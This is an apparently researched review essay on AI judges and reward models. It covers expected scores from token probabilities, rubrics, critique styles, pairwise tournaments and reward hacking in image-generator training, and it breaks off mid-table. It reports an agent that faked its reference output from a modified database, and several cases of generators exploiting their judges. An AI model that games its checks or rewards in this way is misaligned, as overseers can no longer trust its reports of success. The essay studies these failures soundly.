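Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Ordinary judging keeps only the score and discards these probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities, without training the judge any further.

Suppose a judge rates two answers and gives these probabilities to the possible scores:

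| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Most probable score | 7 | 7 |
| Expected score | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The expected score weights each possible score by its probability, so for A it is 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.2. A judge that reports its most probable score rates the two answers as tied at 7, even though it gives 8 a higher probability than 6 for A and a lower one for the other answer.

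The full formula also averages over criteria and repeated evaluations:

$$R=\frac{\bar{s}_{1,1}+\bar{s}_{1,2}+\dots+\bar{s}_{C,K}}{C\times K},\qquad \bar{s}_{c,k}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\phi_g\,p_{c,k,g}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a trajectory (the record of what an agent did), and $C$, $K$ and $G$ are the numbers of criteria, repeats and score tokens. When the judge applies criterion $c$ for the $k$th time, it gives probability $p_{c,k,g}$ to score token $g$, which stands for the number $\phi_g$. The expected score from that evaluation is $\bar{s}_{c,k}$. The judge reads two trajectories side by side, analyses them and then scores each one on a scale of 20 letters. Letters are easier to use than numbers because a model may write 10 as two tokens, the first of which is also the token for 1.

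Using the expected score doesn't replace sampling more critiques, because it averages only over the scores a judge might give after writing one particular critique. If that critique nearly settles the score, almost all the probability falls on one number, and taking the expected score changes little. Chen and colleagues don't report how concentrated EQA-RM's score probabilities are, so it is unclear how much the expected score would help their judge.

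### Why a finer scale breaks ties

Kwok and colleagues point out that a longer scale gives a judge no new information about an answer. It only rounds the judge's estimate less. If a judge estimates that one answer is 71% likely to be right and another 76%, a five-level scale puts both in the fourth level, which runs from 60% to 80%. A 20-level scale puts them in the 15th and 16th levels, so the second answer now ranks higher. That ranking is correct only if the judge's estimates put the two answers in the right order.

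One pair of trajectories shows the effect. An agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. In the successful attempt, it let the original query run for five minutes and compared the output with that of the faster query. In the failed attempt, it abandoned the original query and got its reference output from a modified copy of the database. Evaluations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned this problem, but in mild terms, and usually gave both attempts the top score of 5. The table shows the results of 100 evaluations. The last column counts half of the ties as correct, as if a coin toss had decided them.

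| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tied | Failed attempt higher | Correct with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

Most of the improvement came from reading the probabilities. The longer scale added a further gain of eight, which is small enough to be chance in 100 runs. Expected scores can also rank the failed attempt higher, which the ordinary judge never did here.

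### The scaling study

Kwok and colleagues varied the three quantities in their formula on 200 trajectories from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful trajectory above a failed one.

| What they varied | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens | 73.1% with 1 | 77.5% with 20 |
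| Repeated evaluations | 74.7% with 1 | 77.4% with 16 |
| Criteria | 75.2% to 76.4% with 1 | 78.3% with 3 |

If one score token meant a scale with a single level, every trajectory would get the same score and the judge couldn't rank them. Elsewhere the paper describes this experiment as changing how many token probabilities the method extracts, so the gain of 4.4 points probably reflects fuller use of the probabilities at least as much as a finer scale.

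The researchers explain the gain with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the average gap between correct and incorrect trajectories by the standard deviation of that gap:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c-s_i]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s_c-s_i)}}$$

With 16 repeats, the ratio was 0.775 for one score token, 0.786 for four, 0.797 for 16 and 0.799 for 20. If the gaps followed a bell curve, this increase would raise accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.8%, less than a fifth of the reported gain.

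Ties may explain some of the rest. The accuracy measure requires the successful trajectory to score strictly higher, so it counts every tie as a failure. The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and on 5.5% with 16, while expected scores never tied. In practice, a developer can choose between two tied answers at random and be right half the time.

Another experiment in the paper allows a check. Some companies hide token probabilities from users, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 analyse each pair and then passed its analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. They compared this method with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. The fourth column adds half of the ties to GPT-5.5's accuracy.

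| Evaluations | GPT-5.5, whole numbers | Tied | GPT-5.5 with coin tosses | Expected scores through Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The 5.2-point advantage reported with one evaluation disappears. Gemini, the second model, may have settled some ties correctly but made new mistakes on other pairs, and overall it did no better than chance.

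Expected scores look more useful on robot video, the test closest to EQA-RM's work. Kwok and colleagues gave Qwen 3.6 35B 500 pairs of videos and asked which robot had made more progress on its instructions. Expected scores reached 81.5% with one evaluation and 87.4% with eight, against 70.8% for an ordinary judge using the same model. Even if all the ordinary judge's failures had been ties, breaking them by coin toss would raise it only to 85.4%. Kwok and colleagues also applied the method to RoboReward-8B, a reward model for robot videos, and reduced its average distance from human scores from 1.11 to 0.72. Ties can't explain that result, but it combines expected scores with eight repeats, so how much each contributed is unknown.

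### Adding criteria

The three criteria in the scaling study were whether the agent met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Judging them separately and averaging the scores beat the best single criterion by 1.9 points. It also beat repeating the evaluation 16 times, but the paper doesn't give the number of repeats behind each criterion's score, so the two gains may not have taken the same amount of compute.

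Kwok and colleagues chose these criteria by hand. A judge can also write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each new question. This would give users far more flexibility, but in *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it can make the judge less accurate. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubric before judging, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The judge in Rubric-ARM-8B, a pair of models trained to write rubrics and judge with them, was also slightly more accurate without a rubric (62.0%) than with one (60.8%).

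Using a stronger model to write the rubrics helped on some subjects and hurt on others. The table shows RewardBench 2 accuracy for two judges, with and without rubrics from the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Subject | Qwen3-8B, no rubric | Qwen3-8B, rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.2 | 50.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 77.4 | 88.6 | 87.4 |
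| Mathematics | 59.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Precise instructions | 30.0 | 41.1 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Safety | 69.6 | 53.4 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| Average | 57.0 | 57.0 | 68.3 | 68.7 |

Rubrics suit precise instructions because the question lists what a response must do. They are riskier when the important difference appears only in the responses, because a rubric written from the question alone can't target, for instance, a subtle factual error in one of them. Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify failed judgements by Qwen3-8B and found that missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of them and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24.1%. Telling the judge to treat the rubric as only a suggestion didn't solve the problem.

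Their alternative is a reusable guide for each subject, called a skill. A strong model studies the judge's results on 100 labelled cases, drafts several judging procedures, keeps those that score best on the cases and adds principles to them. The guide then goes into the prompt for every later question on that subject. It raised Qwen3-8B's average to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's to 86.8%. Part of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, since the 100 cases came from the same benchmark as the test questions. The rubric writers had no such cases to learn from. However, a developer with a settled task can also build a guide from labelled cases of that task. Someone using EQA-RM could write one guide for questions about where objects are and another for questions about their state, then check both on labelled answers.

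### Fixed criteria with room for extras

A judge of images or video can combine fixed criteria with others that it chooses after looking at the material. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a judge, UnifiedReward-Flex, which is "personalized" to each prompt and image, not to each user. It always compares two images on how well they match the prompt, their visual quality and their aesthetics. It adds more specific criteria under each of these headings and can also add a new heading. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a creature from East Asian mythology, it added "Narrative & Interaction", because an image of two well-drawn figures ignoring each other would not show the healing that the prompt described.

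The researchers first trained the judge on 90,000 evaluations written by GPT-5.2. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. The judge wrote two evaluations of each pair, and the researchers used the one that chose the right winner as the preferred text. If both did, GPT-5.2 picked the one with better reasoning, and people checked its choice.

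UnifiedReward-Think, the starting model, uses a fixed checklist, so it is the natural comparison. The figures are accuracies on two image and two video benchmarks.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, images | MMRB2, images | GenAI-Bench, video | MJ-Bench, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Adaptive, no DPO | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Adaptive, DPO without the pairs where both were right | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
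| Adaptive, full training | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

The full version scores highest on all four benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its adaptive criteria. But before DPO, the adaptive judge scored lower than the fixed checklist on three of the four. The paper doesn't test a fixed-checklist judge with the same DPO training, so the preference training may account for most of the improvement.

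The extra criteria also take time. Training an image generator took 102 seconds per step with PickScore, which writes no critique, 124 with the fixed checklist and 143 with adaptive criteria. Adaptive criteria added 41 seconds over PickScore, nearly twice the 22 added by the checklist. For a video generator, where producing the videos took most of the time, the adaptive judge added only 8 seconds to a 328-second step.

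### Broad critiques and deep ones

Two critiques of the same length can be detailed in different ways. One might cover eight aspects of an answer in a sentence each, while the other works through a single calculation. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to write each kind.

They split existing critiques into small units, each with a principle, a judgement and a verdict. To make a broad critique, they sampled two critiques of the same pair of responses, merged their units and removed duplicates. To make a deep one, they had a model solve the problem first, then use its solution to judge the responses on at most three principles. A mixed training set used broad critiques for tasks judged by preference, such as chat, and deep ones for tasks with correct answers, such as mathematics and code.

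All the judges started from Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained first on 9,000 written critiques, then through reinforcement learning on 21,000 examples, with a reward that depended only on the final verdict. The table shows their average accuracy after each stage.

| Critiques used in training | Preference, supervised | Correctness, supervised | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
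|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After supervised training, each style improved results on one kind of task and worsened them on the other. The paper's examples suggest why. For a question in Japanese about Afghanistan and Pakistan, the broad critique mentioned that one response was in English, while the deep one focused on the history and omitted this. For a chemistry question, the deep critique identified the most likely reaction, while the broad one favored a longer response that gave the wrong reaction.

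Zhang and colleagues call the effect strictly task-dependent, but it depended less on the task after reinforcement learning, when the deep judge matched the broad one on preference and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness. Based on these figures, a developer who could train only one style would do better with depth.

The experiment also comes closest to comparing critique styles at equal length. Deep critiques averaged 702 tokens at inference, mixed ones 731 and broad ones 824. The mixed judge beat the broad one on both kinds of task while writing 11% less, so its lead can't be explained by longer critiques. But the paper doesn't give the length of the ordinary critiques or compare short and long critiques from the same judge.

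Covering more principles doesn't always improve a broad critique either. When the researchers merged principles from four sampled critiques, the ten most frequent worked better than the full set, probably because principles that appear only once are often irrelevant. Similarly, *Think Twice* (2025) builds a judge that focuses on a few critical dimensions for each task, such as the accuracy of information in a chat, and re-examines them instead of spreading its tokens over a long list.

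Embodied question answering calls for some depth and some breadth. The answer about the chairs is right or wrong, which favours depth, and a deep critique would start by checking whether the chairs at every desk are tucked in. The quality of the trace has several aspects, which favours breadth. EQA-RM sometimes does something like solving the problem first. When it evaluated the backpack answer, it located the backpack before starting the critique, but it then did not compare the bed and the chair as landmarks.

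### Reasoning at length only when it helps

The hybrid judge that Wu and colleagues trained saves tokens by reasoning in writing only when its quick verdict is uncertain. It measures this from the probabilities of its first token, which should be "A" or "B":

$$C^I=|p(A)-p(B)|,\qquad C^T=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in\text{top }k\text{ other tokens}}-\log p(v)$$

$C^I$ is low when the judge gives the two verdicts similar probabilities, and $C^T$ is low when it gives noticeable probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. Suppose A gets 0.52, B gets 0.41, and the two most probable other tokens get 0.04 and 0.03. Then $C^I$ is 0.11 and $C^T$, with $k=2$, is about 3.4. If those other tokens had only 0.0001 each, $C^T$ would be about 9.2. The judge reasons at length only when both values fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the average of that value over the training cases that the judge's quick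 verdict got right.

To switch modes, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt and lets the same model continue. The model doesn't have to process the question and responses again, which would matter even more with video.

Reasoning at length can also turn a correct quick verdict into a wrong one. The hybrid scored 73.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 72.4 when it reasoned every time, though a gap this small may be due to chance. Small judges may gain little from reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), written reasoning raised a judge's average on a multilingual benchmark from 75.57 to 84.45, but the smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety questions even when it reasoned. EQA-RM, with 2 billion parameters, is larger than Qwen3-0.6B but far smaller than most of the judges that benefit from long critiques.

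A pointwise version of the switch could use the spread of the score probabilities to decide whether to write a critique. The judge would stop at a quick score if nearly all the probability was on 4 and 5, but write a critique if the probability was split between 2 and 9. EQA-RM would first need training to give a score without a critique, and the probabilities for that quick score would have to reliably indicate when it was wrong.

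### Judging steps instead of whole responses

Developers can use a score for each step to find where an agent went wrong. The trace about the black backpack has seven parts, and only the last two identify the backpack and give its location. EQA-RM gives a single score of 7 to all seven parts and the answer.

Kwok and colleagues applied their method to single steps. At each step, an agent proposed several actions and the judge chose one. On Terminal-Bench, the agent's success rate rose from 49.8% with one proposal per step to 54.3% with nine. The judge can therefore tell better actions from worse ones to some extent before the outcome is known.

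They also scored unfinished trajectories to see whether the score rises as an agent makes progress. For 500 robot videos, the rank correlation between time and score was 0.966, compared with 0.877 for RoboReward-8B, where 1 means that the score rose at every step. A program that only counted frames would also get 1, so a high correlation doesn't by itself show that the score tracks progress. On coding tasks, the correlation was 0.848 for successful trajectories and 0.769 for failed ones, so the score tended to rise even when the agent was heading for failure. Rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the score is a calibrated estimate of progress, which would require a score of 0.5 to appear about halfway through the task.

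Switching EQA-RM to scoring individual steps would be harder than changing its score scale. Its labels cover whole responses, so checking step scores would require new labels. Evaluating the seven parts separately would also take seven times as many critiques.

### Choosing settings under a token budget

Thirty-two critiques of up to 768 tokens each can take 24,576 tokens for one answer. Chen and colleagues set the 768-token limit for reinforcement learning, and real evaluations are often shorter. EQA-RM's printed output about the backpack is about 340 words long. Only about a quarter of it is in the critique, and about a third comes after the score, where it can't affect the result. A developer could save those tokens without reducing accuracy by stopping the model as soon as it has written the score.

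The budget also has to cover input tokens. In training, EQA-RM's prompts could be up to 8,142 tokens long, so 32 separate evaluations could require processing up to 260,544 tokens. If the software stores and reuses the processed frames, the judge processes them only once. This works best when the frames come first in the prompt, followed by anything that changes between evaluations, such as the criterion.

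With those savings made, a developer could choose the settings in this order:

1. Pick the unit from what will happen to the result. Someone who repairs the agent needs to know which step failed, while someone who ranks answers needs one score for each.
2. Label a few hundred outputs like those the judge will see, and set half aside for a final check.
3. Measure a single evaluation without randomness, then read its expected score if the model's token probabilities are available. This adds almost no tokens.
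4. Try two or three fixed criteria, one at a time and then together, and drop any that lower accuracy. Criteria that the judge writes for itself should pass the same test on every subject.
5. Spend what remains on repeats until the gain levels off. For EQA-RM on ScanNet, eight evaluations would bring most of the fall in squared error that 32 bring.
6. Allow longer critiques only for the cases where a quick score is uncertain and a longer critique has proved more accurate on the labelled outputs.

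This order starts with the changes that need few resources. It may not lead to the best combination, because the settings affect one another. For example, a judge with three criteria may need longer critiques to cover them, and one that uses expected scores may need fewer repeats.

### An equal-budget test of EQA-RM's claim

A direct test would give the same judge the same total number of tokens and let it spend them in different ways. For EQA-RM, the conditions could look like this:

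| Condition | Evaluations per answer | What each one covers | Token limit for each | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many short critiques | 96 | Answer and reasoning | 256 | 24,576 |
| The published setting | 32 | Answer and reasoning | 768 | 24,576 |
| A few long critiques | 12 | Answer and reasoning | 2,048 | 24,576 |
| Separate criteria | 16 for the answer, 16 for the reasoning | One criterion | 768 | 24,576 |

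All four conditions should use the same temperature and the same way of combining scores, with the separate criteria weighted 60% and 40% as before. A fifth condition that outputs only a score would use only a few tokens and would show whether the critiques improve the scores.

The token limits alone wouldn't make the test fair. EQA-RM writes its score near the end, so a limit of 256 tokens could cut it off before the score, and a limit of 2,048 won't make it write more than usual. The prompt has to specify the intended length, and the researchers should report how many tokens EQA-RM used and how often it gave a readable score. If it writes the same 340 words whatever length the prompt specifies, users can't adjust its detail without retraining, and the claim fails however accurate the scores are.

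EQARewardBench is large enough for this comparison. If the score were accurate under only one of two conditions for a fifth of the 1,536 items, a difference in accuracy of about 2.2 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. The untrained Qwen2-VL-2B should be tested under the same conditions, because any flexibility it already has didn't come from EQA-RM's training.

Chen and colleagues claim that EQA-RM produces detailed critiques as well as good scores, but accuracy measures only the scores. To assess the critiques, reviewers could take a sample from each condition and count the true statements about the room, the false ones, and the important faults that each critique missed. Longer critiques will usually contain more true statements and more false ones. In the experiments with Qwen-VL-7B, training on long image descriptions gave much lower accuracy than training on short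 critiques of clear errors. If EQA-RM's long critiques found more real faults without a higher share of false statements, being able to adjust the level of detail would help someone repairing an agent, even if the scores stayed the same.

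## Using the evaluations to select outputs and train other models

Chen and colleagues tested EQA-RM only on existing answers, measuring how close its scores came to the labels. They didn't use it to pick an agent's best answer, train an agent or help one correct a mistake. These uses depend on different parts of the evaluation.

| Use | What the judge must get right | An error that does little harm |
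|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several outputs | The order of the candidates, especially at the top | Scores that are all two points too high |
| Reinforcement learning | The order of outputs, including new kinds that appear as the trained model changes | Scores that are all two points too high, if training subtracts the group average |
| Revision | A real fault that the model is able to fix | A score that is somewhat off |

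EQARewardBench counts a judge's score as accurate if it is within two points of the label, which doesn't test whether the judge ranks answers correctly. Suppose a right answer has a label of 8 and a wrong answer to the same question has a label of 5. If a judge gives the right answer a 6 and the wrong answer a 7, both scores count as accurate, but a developer who selects the higher-scoring answer gets the wrong one.

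### A tournament that skips most pairs

The judge that Kwok and colleagues built reads two agent trajectories at a time, so comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Their pivot tournament needs far fewer. It arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each one with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears first in one prompt and second in the other, which offsets any bias the judge has toward one position. The $k$ candidates with the best results become "pivots". The judge then compares each pivot with every other candidate, including the other pivots.

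Each comparison splits one point between two candidates by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the judge's scores, which range from 0 to 1. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give about 0.57 and 0.43 points. The candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons wins. This slightly favours the pivots, because they are also compared with weak candidates, while the others are compared mostly with pivots.

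For $N$ candidates, the number of comparisons is at most

$$N+k(N-k)+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 20 candidates and three pivots, there are 20 comparisons in the circle, 51 between the pivots and the other candidates, and 3 among the pivots. These add up to 74, but the tournament skips pairs that already met in the circle, so the actual number is between 68 and 70.

Kwok and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench V2, with 20 attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks.

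| How they chose the attempt | Comparisons over all tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

A single pivot gives most of the benefit with a fifth of the comparisons, and the remaining 1.6 points amount to one or two tasks. With few candidates, the tournament saves little. For five candidates and two pivots, the formula gives 12 comparisons, more than the ten possible pairs, and even without repeats the tournament needs eight or nine. For three candidates, the circle already contains every pair. A pointwise judge such as EQA-RM doesn't need a tournament, since it can score 20 answers in 20 evaluations.

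### Gains in coding and robotics

The main coding results come from selecting among small groups of candidates. On Terminal-Bench V2, choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so selection achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the three candidates came from three different models. The models averaged 76.1%, selection reached 78.2%, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% alone, so running all three and judging the results solved about seven more problems.

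In robotics, the judge's 87.4% accuracy at telling which of two robots made more progress beat three reward models built for robots, the best of which scored 81.4%. That is still a test of the judge and not of a robot. Kwok and colleagues trained one robot policy, on a simulated task involving a ketchup bottle. The reward at each step was

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\lambda\rho_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the simulator's own reward for success, $\rho_t$ is the judge's estimate of progress and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 1. The robot needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach the same success rates and finished at 76% instead of 69%, averaged over five runs. By default, the researchers added the progress reward only to attempts that had succeeded, so the robot couldn't collect it by appearing to make progress and then failing. The result supports using a judge to supplement a reliable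 signal of success, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge is the only source of reward.

They also used the judge to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, a reward for correctness alone provides no training signal. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning gives those answers different scores, and it cut the number of training steps by about 10%. However, the model may learn to write wrong arguments that are convincing enough to score well.

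### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Picking the best of five images uses only images that the generator would have made anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so an unusual kind of image that the judge overrates can become common. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result of training has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

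Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of output $y$ before and after training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of a generator's images have a glossy finish that the judge wrongly scores 1.0, while the rest score 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of glossy images to others by $e^5$, or about 148, so glossy images become 60% of the output. On a benchmark of images generated before training, the same mistake could affect only about 1% of the images.

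Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it stands for doesn't. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes visual reward models as more susceptible to it.

### RewardDance and the size of the judge

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that generative reward models are harder to exploit, and that exploiting them gets harder as they get larger. Their judge compares a new image with a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token "yes", meaning that the new image is better. The reference is one of the best of several images that the generator made before reinforcement learning.

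They trained judges of five sizes and used each to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. People then checked whether the images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The maximum score was 100. In the table, "familiar" comparisons come from the same source as the judge's training data, and "unfamiliar" ones come from public datasets.

| Judge's parameters | Judge's accuracy, familiar | Judge's accuracy, unfamiliar | FLUX.1-dev after training | Seedream 3.0 after training |
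|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Video generation also improved more with larger judges. The researchers measured the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained generator's video, minus the share in which they preferred the original's. This difference rose from 28 percentage points with the smallest judge to 49 with the largest for videos made from text, and from 29 to 47 for videos made from a starting image.

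These human ratings are good evidence that larger judges train better generators, but the evidence about exploitation is weaker. Wu and colleagues found that rewards from the 26-billion-parameter judge still varied widely late in training, while rewards from the smallest judges settled into a narrow range. They interpret the narrow range to mean that the generator had found a few high-scoring images and kept producing them. But rewards also settle when a generator becomes reliably good, and a noisy judge can keep them spread out. A direct test would be to collect human ratings throughout training and check whether they fall while the reward rises.

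The generative format also accounts for little of the gain. With 8-billion-parameter judges, replacing a scalar score with the probability of "yes" raised FLUX.1-dev's result from 70.8 to 71.6 and Seedream's from 80.7 to 81.0. Adding the reference image raised them to 73.0 and 81.6. Training the judge to explain its verdicts raised Seedream's result to 83.6. But when the judge supplies rewards, it gives its verdict before any explanation, so the generator's reward never depends on a written critique.

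### Are critiques harder to exploit?

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it measures the trained generators on a separate benchmark. Its 8-billion-parameter judge scores an image from 1 to 4 on up to four aspects, such as how well the image follows the request, and justifies each score. The paper compares this judge with MultiReward, which returns only a number, and with Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model prompted to act as a judge.

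The table gives the plain average of the ten categories in UniGenBench++, which range from style to logic. The paper's overall scores equal that average for the untrained generators but exceed it by up to 4.8 points for most of the trained ones, which inflates the gains from training.

| Generator | Untrained | MultiReward | Prompted Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
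| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.7 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

Training with MultiReward made all three generators worse. For Qwen-Image, the reward rose while the images visibly deteriorated, which is reward hacking. This did not happen here with either of the judges that write critiques.

The missing critique may not be the cause, however. MultiReward and RationalRewards also differ in training data and base model, and Wang and colleagues note that MultiReward can't distinguish well among a strong generator's images. In image editing, EditReward, a scalar model made for that task, didn't cause such damage. It raised one editor's score on the ImgEdit benchmark from 3.52 to 3.66 and barely changed another's, from 4.27 to 4.25. RationalRewards raised the same two editors' scores to 3.84 and 4.38.

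*R-Align* (2026) reports a case that contradicts the general claim. It compares two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same language model under the same conditions. The judges had similar scores on reward-model benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily under both. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B was exploited even though it wrote out its evaluations and had more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B. The experiment used text, so it doesn't refute RewardDance's results for images, but it shows that a written evaluation isn't a safeguard in itself.

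### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

The *R-Align* result also shows that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor predictor of training results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger language models.

One reason is that a benchmark contains a fixed set of outputs, while training keeps producing new ones. In the RewardDance table, the 4-billion-parameter judge was four points less accurate on familiar comparisons than the 2-billion-parameter one, yet training with it produced a much better Seedream. Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons followed Seedream's results more closely, but the table has only five judges, which also differ in size, so it can't establish that this accuracy is the better predictor.

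Scores can also be accurate without distinguishing better attempts from worse ones. If EQA-RM gave eight attempts at a question a 7 each, every score would count as accurate for labels from 5 to 9. But because the scores are identical, the group would give GRPO no training signal.

The result also depends on the model being trained. Replacing the smallest RewardDance judge with the largest raised Seedream's score by 9.9 points but FLUX.1-dev's by only 2.9. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well it would pick the best of several outputs, but that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. It advises developers to reuse the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of simply taking the finished model.

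### Ten criteria and a single verdict

A judge that evaluates ten criteria still has to give a training algorithm one number per output. Wang and colleagues average the scores for each aspect. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), the judge instead reads a detailed rubric and then picks the better of two images.

To build the rubric, a vision-language model looks at pairs of images that people have compared and writes criteria that explain each preference. A second call checks whether the criteria lead to the choice people made. If they don't, the model revises them up to five times before discarding them. Another call merges the surviving criteria into one list. The printed list for image generation has ten headings, including lighting, anatomy and legible text. The process can work from as few as 100 pairs. The training procedure uses one fixed list per task, although the paper describes its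 criteria as specific to each prompt.

During training, the generator makes two images for a prompt. The reward for image $y$ compared with image $y'$ is

$$r(y;y')=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the judge prefers } y\\ -0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

There are good reasons to discard the detail at this point. If the reward is an average of the scores for each criterion, a generator can make up for a missing object with better lighting, whereas a judge that weighs the criteria together can treat the missing object as decisive. A fixed reward also gives the generator nothing extra for winning by a wide margin. Song and colleagues found that a reward that grew with the gap between scores made training collapse.

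But the single verdict loses information. If both images put the bench in front of the tree instead of behind it, one of them still earns +1. Every step the generator took to turn noise into an image also gets the same reward, although early steps set the layout and later ones the details. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that reward steps separately. One of them, DenseGRPO, raised the score on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects and attributes, from 0.71 to 0.74.

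The verdicts are noisy too. Swapping the order of the two images lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 92.2% to 64.4%, even with the rubric. Examples based on human preferences reduced the gap from 27.8 points to 8.9. Both images come from the same generator, so a preference for one position shouldn't push training in a consistent direction, but it makes many of the rewards arbitrary.

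With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, training raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80. Without the rubric, the same judge and training method reached 0.77. Most of the gain therefore came from having a strong model compare pairs, and the rubric added 0.03. The paper rates its method's risk of reward hacking as low but reports no experiment that measures it.

### Turning a critique into a better request

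Revision is the use that most depends on the text of the critique. Wang and colleagues test it with a loop that leaves the generator's weights alone:

1. The generator makes or edits an image as the user asked.
2. The judge scores it on each aspect, explains the scores and writes a more specific request that addresses the faults.
3. If any score is below 3 out of 4, the generator tries again with the new request. The loop allows one revision.

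The critique adds about 0.4 seconds per image, plus the time for a second image when the first one fails.

The researchers trained the judge on about 80,000 pairs of images for which people had recorded a preference but no reasons. A larger model, told which image people preferred, wrote an evaluation of each pair. A second query checked whether the evaluation led to the same preference, and about 72% did. They present this check as a filter against invented faults, but its published prompt includes only the evaluation and not the images, so an invented fault can pass if it counts against the image people didn't prefer.

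The comparison on PICA-Bench, which tests whether edited images obey physics, is the most informative because it includes a control that rewrites the request without first looking at an image.

| Method | Flux.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
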